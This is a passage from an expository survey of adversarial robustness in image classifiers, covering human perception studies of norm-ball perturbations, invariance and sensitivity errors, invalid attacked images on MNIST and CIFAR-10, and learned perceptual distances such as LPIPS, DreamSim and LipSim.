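Comparing pixel distance with what people see only makes sense if people roughly agree on what looks close. To check, the researchers showed 20 participants up to 20 altered versions of each of ten pictures and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. On average, a participant's five picks differed from the group's by 0.73 picks, compared with 1.18 for the five closest by L1 distance. L1 therefore matched the group less well than individual participants did, but it differed on only about one pick in five.

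Salamati and colleagues also attacked MNIST networks trained to be robust within an L-infinity ball. At a training radius of 0.1, a one-step attack of the same radius succeeded on 10% of digits. The human-guided search succeeded on 73.3%, counting only digits that people could still read. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the two attacks, because the one-step attack is weak and the human-guided search could leave the ball. But the result shows that networks trained this way can fail on readable digits that a person picked for their similarity to the original.

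### Why a larger radius does not help

Enlarging the ball to include harmless-looking changes that lie outside it doesn't work, for reasons shown by a much older argument from image processing. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered a grey photograph of Albert Einstein in eleven ways and measured each result's mean squared error, the average squared difference per pixel. This is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, so pictures with equal error lie on a sphere around the original.

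Six of the altered photographs had errors between 306 and 313, so they were at almost the same L2 distance from the original. One was only a little brighter than the original, while others were badly blurred or damaged by compression. The photographs that Wang and Bovik had rotated slightly or shifted sideways looked almost unchanged, but the rotated ones had errors of 577 and 590, and the shifted ones had errors of 871 and 873. An L2 ball large enough to include the shifted photographs needs a radius about 1.7 times the distance of the blurred one, so no radius can include all the harmless changes without also including the blurred photograph and much worse ones.

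The same happens on CIFAR-10. An L2 ball would need a radius of 9.8 to include the moved edge. Sharif and colleagues found pictures at a distance of only 6 that people labelled correctly 57% of the time, so a ball of radius 9.8 would include pictures that no longer show their original class. An L-infinity ball would need a radius of 1, and a ball that large contains every possible picture.

The problem, according to Wang and Bovik, is that all these norms depend only on the sizes of the individual changes, not on their signs, their locations or the original image. Adding 20 to every pixel makes a photograph slightly brighter, and every norm of that change is the same as if 20 were added or subtracted at random, which covers the photograph in grain. The visibility of grain also depends on the image. In a photograph of Einstein, grain of uniform strength shows clearly on his smooth face and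 hardly at all in the textured areas.

A single radius sets the same limit for every pixel, although changes are easier to see in some pixels than in others. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a map that estimates the smallest visible change for each pixel. The map permits larger changes where local contrast is strong, and larger changes in blue than in red or green, because the eye is less sensitive to blue. Careful placement seems to help attackers too. In a study of adversarial patches, *IAP* (2025), 28 participants detected 4.2% of the patches from a method that considers visibility when placing and shaping them, compared with 94.5% from an older method. Some of that gap may come from the strength of the changes rather than their position.

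### The case for a smaller ball

Defenders of pixel norms can instead shrink the ball until nobody notices any change within it. Wang and Bovik's distortions were strong. Their error of 309 corresponds to a typical change of about 18 levels per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, while an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows about 2. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

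Recent studies partly support this reply. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side, making 780 judgements at each noise limit. At the lowest limit, 4/255, they did no better than chance. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that participants almost always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255. Unlike the volunteers in the first study, however, they detected changes at 4/255 with some consistency, as they did at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

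Some recent papers are more careful about claiming that their changes to images are imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its 8/255 changes as small but sometimes perceptible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, also does not call its altered images imperceptible.

Each of these studies tests only the patterns that one attack produced, but the reply is about every pattern in the ball. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows how much patterns can differ in visibility. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same L-infinity limit of 16, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All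 40 images were altered, so these figures show relative visibility, not detection rates. A safe radius has to be small enough to hide the most conspicuous pattern, and in Sen and colleagues' study half of the participants had noticed the square on the panda by 6/255.

How much noise people notice also depends on the material. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined physical examples and voted on which noise levels counted as imperceptible. They accepted an L-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

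Even if researchers find a small enough radius, using it gives up half of the original claim. The ball would contain only changes that people miss, but it would exclude many others that they also miss, including the moved edge and the slight rotations. On Sen and colleagues' cat image, participants noticed a large central square at a median of 12 steps, so a limit that hides the square must be below 12. That limit also excludes the scattered red dots at 50 steps, which more than half of the participants still missed. A model that is robust within this smaller ball may still fail on those dots.

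## Perturbations inside the ball that change the right answer

Automatic marking works only if every picture in the norm ball has the same right answer as the picture at its centre. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 without leaving the ball, a model that still answers "3" is marked right and a model that correctly answers "5" is marked wrong. Sharif and colleagues made people misread altered pictures, but mostly at distances well above the usual limits. Later studies looked for such pictures inside balls where models had high reported robustness, and in one case proven robustness.

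### Two kinds of error

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the right answer for every input as its oracle label, the true class given by a labelling oracle, O. For handwritten digits, the oracle stands for people who look at a picture and name the digit, or put the picture in a "garbage class" if they can't see one.

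Take a picture x that the model f classifies correctly, and an altered version x* within the radius, so that ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The model can go wrong in two ways:

- In a sensitivity error, the model changes its answer: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an invariance error, the model keeps its answer although the oracle label has changed to another valid class: f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The norm-ball game counts only sensitivity errors. Its definition doesn't mention O(x*), because it assumes that the oracle label is the same throughout the ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier preprint from the same five researchers, made O(x*) = O(x) an explicit condition. Under that version, a picture whose true class had changed would not count against the model, but someone would have to check each picture.

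The distinction goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which traced neural networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs to these two sources. That paper set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added one because invariance errors are otherwise too easy to find. If a model mistakes one ordinary 3 for an 8, then without a limit that 3 counts as an invariance example for every 8 in the dataset.

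A model that answers "frog" to every picture has no sensitivity errors at any radius, but makes an invariance error whenever someone turns a frog into something else. Jacobsen and colleagues also give a less obvious example, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Changes of less than about 0.5 per pixel rarely affect the rounded picture, so the classifier is very robust in L-infinity. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in a grey just below 0.5. People see a 4, but the rounding removes the new strokes and the classifier still answers "1".

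A single model can also make the two errors on different inputs. In another of Jacobsen and colleagues' examples, points of one class lie at distance 1 from the centre of a 500-dimensional space, and points of the other class lie at distance 1.3. The model ignores 10 coordinates when it estimates a point's distance from the centre, but it still classifies nearly all ordinary test points correctly. An attacker can move an inner point outwards along the ignored coordinates until it reaches distance 1.3, which changes its class but not the model's answer. On an outer point, the attacker can shrink the coordinates the model uses and stretch the ignored ones, keeping the total distance at 1.3, so that the model misclassifies a point whose class hasn't changed. A test for sensitivity errors alone finds nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

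### Why no single radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. L-p norms are not aligned for photographs. In one of their ImageNet examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible.

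Their argument uses the distance from x to the nearest picture of another class:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is a valid class other than O(x).

When the distance is misaligned at x, some harmless alteration x₁ lies farther away than ε*(x), although it still shows the original class. The developer then has to choose a radius:

- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains a picture of another class. A model that is robust throughout the ball must give that picture the old label, which is an invariance error.
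- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₁. The model may then change its answer on x₁, which is a sensitivity error to a harmless change.

Robustness in a ball that is too large forces an invariance error, but robustness in a small ball only leaves a sensitivity error possible, since the model could still classify x₁ correctly for some other reason. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm ball can't guarantee that a model avoids both errors, not that every model must make one of them.

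The goldfinch example needs an L2 radius of 19, far above the radius of 3 that developers commonly use to train robust ImageNet models. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any dataset with small objects, because an attacker can cover a small object with a small L2 change. They also cite an L-infinity case in which a pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

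One might hope to replace the norm with an aligned distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because either can be turned into the other:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They collect ten labelled pictures, one of each digit.
2. To classify a new picture, they measure its distance to each of the ten and give it the label of the nearest.
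3. If the new picture shows a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine, so the answer is right. The same holds for every digit, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.
4. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. They define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

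A developer who had an aligned distance would therefore no longer need adversarial training. But alignment is a very strong requirement, since every possible picture of a 7 must be closer to a given 7 than any picture of a 1 is. The lemma doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that is wrong about fewer changes than L2 or L-infinity is.

### Digits that changed class

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to test whether invariance errors occur at the radii researchers used, because it was the only dataset on which models had become robust within large norm balls. The standard L-infinity radius for MNIST was 0.3.

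Goodfellow's closest two digits of different classes are 0.76 apart, but that distance doesn't guarantee that a radius of 0.3 is safe. An attacker isn't restricted to pictures from the dataset, and people can recognise a digit that doesn't exactly match one in the dataset. The picture halfway between the two digits is 0.38 from each, so balls of radius 0.4 around them overlap, and no model can give both original labels throughout both balls.

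Tramèr and colleagues' program made its altered digits without using any information about the models they would later test:

1. It took a test digit, such as an 8, and all training digits of other classes.
2. It rotated, shifted, slanted and resized the training digits by amounts that should not change what they show, and looked for a version close to the 8. For L-infinity it considered only target classes that had given convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1.
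3. For L-infinity, it moved every pixel of the test digit towards the chosen digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4.
4. For L0, it grouped the pixels that differed strongly between the two digits and tried changing only some of the groups. A generative network scored how plausible each result looked. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the norm limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. People who saw the same unaltered digit all agreed on its label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed for the other two.

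| Norm and size of change | Method | Share of digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Under the paper's stated rule, a label counts as changed if at least 70% of the judges agree on the same new digit, but some of the figures seem to use a looser rule. The 2019 preprint reports the same 21% for the program at 0.3, but also reports that only 14 of the 100 digits met the 70% standard. The 21% figure probably counts every digit whose most common answer changed.

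The researchers next ran several models on the digits whose labels had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label on 33% of them, which is only seven of 21 digits. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, built for that radius, gave the new label on none. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used, since the baseline in the 2019 preprint got all of these digits wrong as well.

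A second experiment gives better evidence that training for robustness causes the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design at L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

Training also increased invariance errors beyond the training radius, where it added little robustness. A network trained at radius 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

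### A certificate for the wrong label

A proof of robustness doesn't help if it uses the wrong label. In 2019 another team published an MNIST model with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 digits that their program had altered by that amount, including those whose labels had not changed. The model's output matched the original dataset label on 96% of them, but matched the human judges' label on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the judges' label on 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

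One would expect these numbers from a model that simply repeats the original label. People changed their answer on 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original label was still right on 63% and 12%, respectively.

The proof is correct. It guarantees that the model will give the dataset's label everywhere in the ball, but people disagree with that label in parts of the ball. The 12% comes from pictures that a researcher designed to change class, so it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy on typical digits.

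### Why a model can be too robust and still score well

The certified model did well on the ordinary MNIST test set. This is surprising, because a model insensitive to changes large enough to turn one digit into another ought to confuse ordinary digits too. Tramèr and colleagues explain the result with "overly robust features", which are properties of a picture that predict the label in a particular dataset and are hard to change, but don't determine what the picture shows.

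Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This is presumably a poor way to tell whether a digit is an 8, since people can write an 8 with thick or thin strokes. But in MNIST, where the digits are centred and cleaned up, it predicts 8s fairly well, and L-infinity noise of 0.4 hardly affects it. A model can use such features and still pass the standard test, because the dataset doesn't contain the images on which they fail.

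They also give a mathematical version with two classes, −1 and +1. Write z for the true class of an input. The input has these features:

- x₁ is z/2, so it is always +0.5 or −0.5. The oracle looks only at its sign.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- The remaining d features are random noise with variance k, whose average leans very slightly towards z, by 1/√d.

Among all possible inputs, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the true class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs, which in the example lowers k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class about 99% of the time. The dataset also contains a few wrong labels, so x₁ doesn't predict the labels perfectly.

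A model that uses only the sign of x₂ now has about 99% accuracy on the dataset. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can flip its sign, so the model's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is also about 99%. But moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true class, so an attacker limited to the same radius can make the model disagree with the oracle on every input.

The most robust model on this dataset is too invariant, but a model trained for the highest ordinary accuracy has the opposite fault of being too sensitive. It combines all the features, including the many weak ones. An attacker can shift each weak feature by an amount on the order of 1/√d, or roughly 0.01 when d is 10,000, and the shifts together produce a wrong answer.

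The example shows how a benchmark can reward excessive robustness, but not how common such features are in real photographs. Ordinary training doesn't prevent excessive invariance either. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier work often found undefended networks whose internal signals were nearly the same for very different pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues consider that finding compatible with their own results, which concern a model's final answer within a limited distance of the original input.

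### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 radius

While studying how far larger models and more data could raise the leaderboard score, Bartoldson and colleagues found signs that perturbations can change the right answer even at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The problem may therefore not be specific to MNIST, where a radius of 0.3 is almost ten times as large.

They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. One of them predicts the loss on attacked test pictures from the number of weights N and the number of training pictures D. For generated pictures as good as real ones, it is

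loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their models, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of about 89.8%, so they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

This limit depends on the assumptions. An alternative formula in the same paper has a remaining loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87%. The first formula leaves a loss of 0.56, or about 84%, if the training pictures are as good as those from one of their best generators. All of these figures extrapolate well beyond the 73.71% that their best model reached. Getting close to 90% would also be impractical. They estimate that it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's fast processors.

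To see why the prediction stopped short of 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures that their record model had misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified each picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

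In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280 pictures, the model and most of the human judges gave the same answer, but the benchmark counts it as wrong because it differs from the original label. In one example, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

The researchers then estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. The average human judge labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 fooling pictures correctly, or 64%. They assumed that people would also get the 7,371 pictures right that the model got right:

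(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the fooling pictures correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation. If one removes the 727 invalid images, 9,273 remain, and the model's score rises from 73.71% to

7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

The estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the model is closer to human performance than its leaderboard score suggests, and that the limit near 90% comes at least partly from the attack rather than the models.

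The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted limit is suggestive, but the human figure has weaknesses. All three judges were members of the team and had no special training for the task. They also did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been hard to recognise before the attack.

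The more important assumption is that people would give the other 7,371 pictures their original labels, which nobody checked. If the attack changed what some of these pictures show, the model's unchanged answers on them would be invariance errors that the benchmark counts as successes. The study examined only the model's failures, so it could find scoring mistakes that lowered the model's score but not ones that raised it. The corrected score of 79.49% could therefore be too high.

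As the researchers point out, the 90.46% indicates how often the correct class is still visible. It doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attacker designed these pictures to fool one particular network, not the judges.

### Attacks on robust models change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, suggest that an attack on a neural network can turn a horse into a dog for human viewers too, depending on which network is attacked. They altered ImageNet photographs of animals by attacking either an ordinary network or adversarially trained ones. They then showed the results to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds per image and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

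Changes made with the ordinary network had little effect on people. When the changes had an L2 size of 30 and were made with a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, participants chose something other than the original category in about 90% of their answers. When the changes targeted a particular category, participants chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same L2 limit, had almost no effect.

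Gaziv and colleagues call a change of 30 small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because people can still recognise objects under random noise of that size. But a change of 30 is ten times the network's training radius, and it typically shifts each colour value by about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The study therefore doesn't show that people change their answers within the usual ImageNet radii. People also needed a change about twice as large as a comparable robust network did for the same effect.

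The short viewing time is also a limitation because an oracle label should come from careful judges. In follow-up tests, however, the effect was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Bartoldson and colleagues' judges worked at their own pace and still misread many pictures.

These results suggest that the assumption behind automatic marking becomes less safe as models improve. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly produce changes that mean nothing to people, so the original label remains right, but attacks on robust networks have to change features that people also use. Fort reports an informal example from 2024 with his multi-resolution defence. When he showed attacked pictures to a lecture audience and offered a limited set of classes, people agreed with the attacker's target class. He gives no counts, but questions the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters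 the class people see.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller radius, but this excludes more harmless changes and may not prevent invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST networks made more of these errors than an undefended network, even after training at radii below 0.1. The errors occurred on digits outside the small training balls.

A separate radius for each image would fit the data better than a single radius. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that one radius for the whole dataset may be hard to justify. Each image's radius should ideally be just below its own ε*(x). But finding ε*(x) means finding the nearest image that people would put in another class, and a search gives only an upper bound on that distance. At 0.4, the program changed the label of 37% of digits, while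 a person with an image editor changed 88%. Radii based on the program's search would therefore have been too large for many digits. Even perfect radii would prevent only invariance errors within the ball, because harmless changes larger than ε*(x) would still lie outside it.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, is meant to stop a model from using overly robust features. In the two-class example, a developer who knew that x₂ and the noise features were irrelevant could randomise them in training, leaving the model only x₁ to rely on. Tramèr and colleagues tried a practical version on MNIST by rotating and shifting each digit slightly before attacking it. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, and high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as it should. But the models trained at large radii still did worse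 than an undefended network.

Jacobsen and colleagues also suggest invertible networks, which can't discard information about a picture before their final layer. They present this as a promising direction but did not test it.

Removing invalid images addresses the scoring problem directly, but it loses much of the convenience that made the norm ball attractive. An attack produces different images for each model, so people would have to judge a new set for every model on the leaderboard. They would also have to check the images that the model got right, or the correction could only raise scores. The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". They call this result preliminary and don't estimate how often it happens.

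Fort would count a changed answer as a failure only if the attack had left the features that matter to people intact, which again requires someone to judge the picture. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses the standard definition, which requires a robust network to give the original label to every picture within 8/255 of the original. If an attack made the same 727 CIFAR-10 pictures invalid for every model, a model could score above 92.73% only by giving some of them their original labels, which no longer fit.

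## Distances learned from human judgement or from data

A perfectly aligned distance would amount to a perfect classifier, but an imperfect distance could still separate harmless changes from harmful ones better than a pixel norm does. Researchers have tried to build such distances from human judgements, from how much brightness must move and how far to turn one picture into another, from paired photographs, from labelled training data and from image generators. All of these approaches keep the game's worst-case search and fixed limit, and replace only the rule ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε for which altered pictures the attacker may submit.

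### How LPIPS compares two pictures

The best-known learned distance is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built from ordinary image classifiers. A classifier of this kind processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, called channels, that respond to features such as edges and textures. LPIPS compares a picture x with another picture x₀ as follows:

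1. It runs both pictures through the same network and records the output of several layers.
2. At each grid position, it divides the list of channels by the list's L2 length, so that only the pattern matters and not its overall strength.
3. It subtracts one picture's list from the other's and multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements.
4. It squares and adds up the results, averages them over the positions in each layer, and adds up the layers.

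As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖ wₗ ⊙ ( ŷₗ,ₕ,ᵥ(x) − ŷₗ,ₕ,ᵥ(x₀) ) ‖₂²,

where ŷₗ,ₕ,ᵥ is the normalised list at row h and column v of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid, wₗ contains the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The weights come from a dataset of 484,000 human judgements. In most of them, a person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and faults typical of image-processing networks.

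People often disagree on this task, so a person scores only 73.9% on average, while guessing scores 50%. L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored 68.9% even without the learned weights, about halfway between L2 and people. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, so the advantage seems to come from what a network learns in training.

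Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on the human judgements. This improved the score on distortions like those in the training data but lowered it on the output of real image-processing software. They warn that similarity has several senses, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. None of their distortions came from an attacker searching for pictures that LPIPS would misjudge.

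### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a threat model that allows every change people can't see. Nobody can calculate the true perceptual distance, so they used LPIPS in its place. Their version leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root, which gives the constraint

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where x̃ is the altered picture and φ(x) is one long list of the network's normalised outputs for x. The perturbation set is therefore an L2 ball in the network's internal signals instead of in pixels. It leaves out visible changes that keep the class, such as a sticker on an object.

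Ordinary PGD doesn't work well here, because there is no simple formula for moving a picture back inside the limit. The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, instead charges the attacker for exceeding the limit. It searches for the x̃ that maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class y. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the overshoot, at a price set by λ. The attack runs like this:

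1. The attacker starts from the original picture plus a little random noise, with λ = 0.01.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient of the whole expression and scales it to length 1.
3. A small trial move in that direction shows how quickly LPIPS changes, so the attacker can choose a step of the desired LPIPS length.
4. The attacker takes the step and repeats the process, with steps that shrink from ε to ε/10.
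5. If the result is outside the limit, the attacker multiplies λ by 10 and searches again. There are five rounds, so λ can reach 100.
6. If the final picture is still outside, the attacker moves it back to the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training uses this attack in Madry and colleagues' min-max problem. To save time, the developer uses a single run in which λ rises from 1 to 10, and skips the attack's last step. Some training pictures then lie outside the limit, which would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. The developer can measure LPIPS with a fixed AlexNet or with the classifier being trained. In the second case, the distance changes during training.

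Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. They used five attacks not used in the perceptual training: L-infinity, L2, changes to the picture's JPEG compression data, bending the picture, and recolouring it. In the table, "all five" is the share of pictures on which a model withstands every attack.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five |
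|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, measured with AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| Perceptual, measured with the classifier itself | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The rise from 12.3% to 32.5% comes from greater robustness to the bending and recolouring attacks. Against the other three attacks, the best perceptual model is slightly worse than the L2 model. To explain the gain, the researchers measured pictures altered by all five attacks. The changes differed greatly in size under pixel norms, so a ball that covered them all would need a huge radius. LPIPS distances were similar for changes that were about equally visible, so one moderate limit covered them.

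On CIFAR-10, perceptual training loses more accuracy. The AlexNet variant withstands all four attacks (L-infinity, L2, bending and recolouring) on 27.8% of pictures, compared with 1.0% for L-infinity training. But it would do worse on the leaderboard, because it classifies only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly (against 86.8%) and has 28.7% robust accuracy in the usual L-infinity ball (against 49.0%).

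Perceptual training also gives little protection within the perturbation set it trains on. The Lagrangian attack, using AlexNet to measure distance, lowers the accuracy of the best ImageNet-100 model to 2.4% and that of the best CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%. A model can do this badly and still resist other kinds of attack, probably because the perceptual ball is much larger than the sets it nearly contains, so a model can improve on those sets and still fail elsewhere in the ball.

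### The human study behind the distance

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of pictures to check whether LPIPS suits adversarial changes as well as ordinary distortions. Online participants saw each picture in a pair for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and then said whether the two were the same. The altered pictures came from the five attacks and two perceptual attacks, each at three strengths. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

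The average LPIPS distance for an attack at a given strength correlated closely with the share of "different" answers (0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet). L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks these attacks by how visible they are to people. It is weaker evidence about individual pictures, because averaging over an attack hides the cases where LPIPS and people disagree, and an attacker needs only one such case. The viewing conditions also favoured the attacker, since participants couldn't compare the pictures side by side.

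### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure distance, so the same gradient methods that fool a classifier can fool it too. An attacker can look for a change that people hardly see but that produces a large distance, so that the perceptual ball wrongly excludes it. The attacker can also look for an obvious change that produces a small distance, so that the ball wrongly includes it.

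Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, demonstrated the first error. They searched for L-infinity changes of at most 0.05 (about 13/255) that would raise LPIPS as much as possible. Nearly all ImageNet-100 validation pictures ended up more than 0.5 from their originals, a distance at which they expect people to see a difference. The 0.5 threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' unweighted, square-rooted version of LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* also describes changes of 0.05 as nearly imperceptible but does not test this with people, and other studies found that people sometimes notice smaller changes.

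DreamSim, a more recent distance, has the same weakness. It combines the outputs of three large vision networks and agrees with people on 96.2% of the comparisons in NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgements about synthetic pictures. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference picture in each comparison to make DreamSim choose the wrong match. Agreement fell to 46.3% when the alterations had an L2 size of 0.5, and to 0.9% at 2.0. An L2 change of 2.0, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about 1.3 levels out of 255.

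To make LPIPS more robust, the R-LPIPS team applied adversarial training to the distance itself. They attacked one of the two distorted patches in each comparison in the LPIPS training data, and trained the weights so that the distance still matched the human judgement. On patches distorted by neural networks, an attack of 8/255 on one patch lowered the original LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%. The retrained version's agreement fell only to 74.8%.

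They then used the new distance to limit the Lagrangian attack on two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 models. At a limit of 0.5, the models' accuracy was 0.0% and 0.2%, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% when ordinary LPIPS set the limit. The paper presents this as a stronger attack, but the new distance gives small perturbations lower values than LPIPS does, so a limit of 0.5 may simply allow larger changes. The paper shows examples in which the change is hard to see, but it has no human study comparing how visible the changes are under the two distances.

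### Certified and more robust distances

LipSim is a perceptual distance with a provable limit on how much a perturbation δ can change it. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, so its output never moves farther than its input: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. All outputs have length 1, and the distance between two pictures is 1 − f(x)·f(x′), where · is the dot product.

Suppose that LipSim, like the human judges, finds x₀ closer to the reference x than x₁ is. The margin of that decision is

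M = d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀) = f(x)·( f(x₀) − f(x₁) ).

If an attacker changes x by δ, then f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖₂, so the margin shrinks by at most ‖δ‖₂ × ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. The decision can't flip as long as

‖δ‖₂ < M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

For example, if the two distances are 0.3 and 0.5, and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.8 apart, no L2 change smaller than (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25 can reverse the choice. Earlier certificates for perceptual distances were slow because they relied on averaging over many noisy copies of each picture, and Ghazanfari and colleagues describe those earlier bounds as loose.

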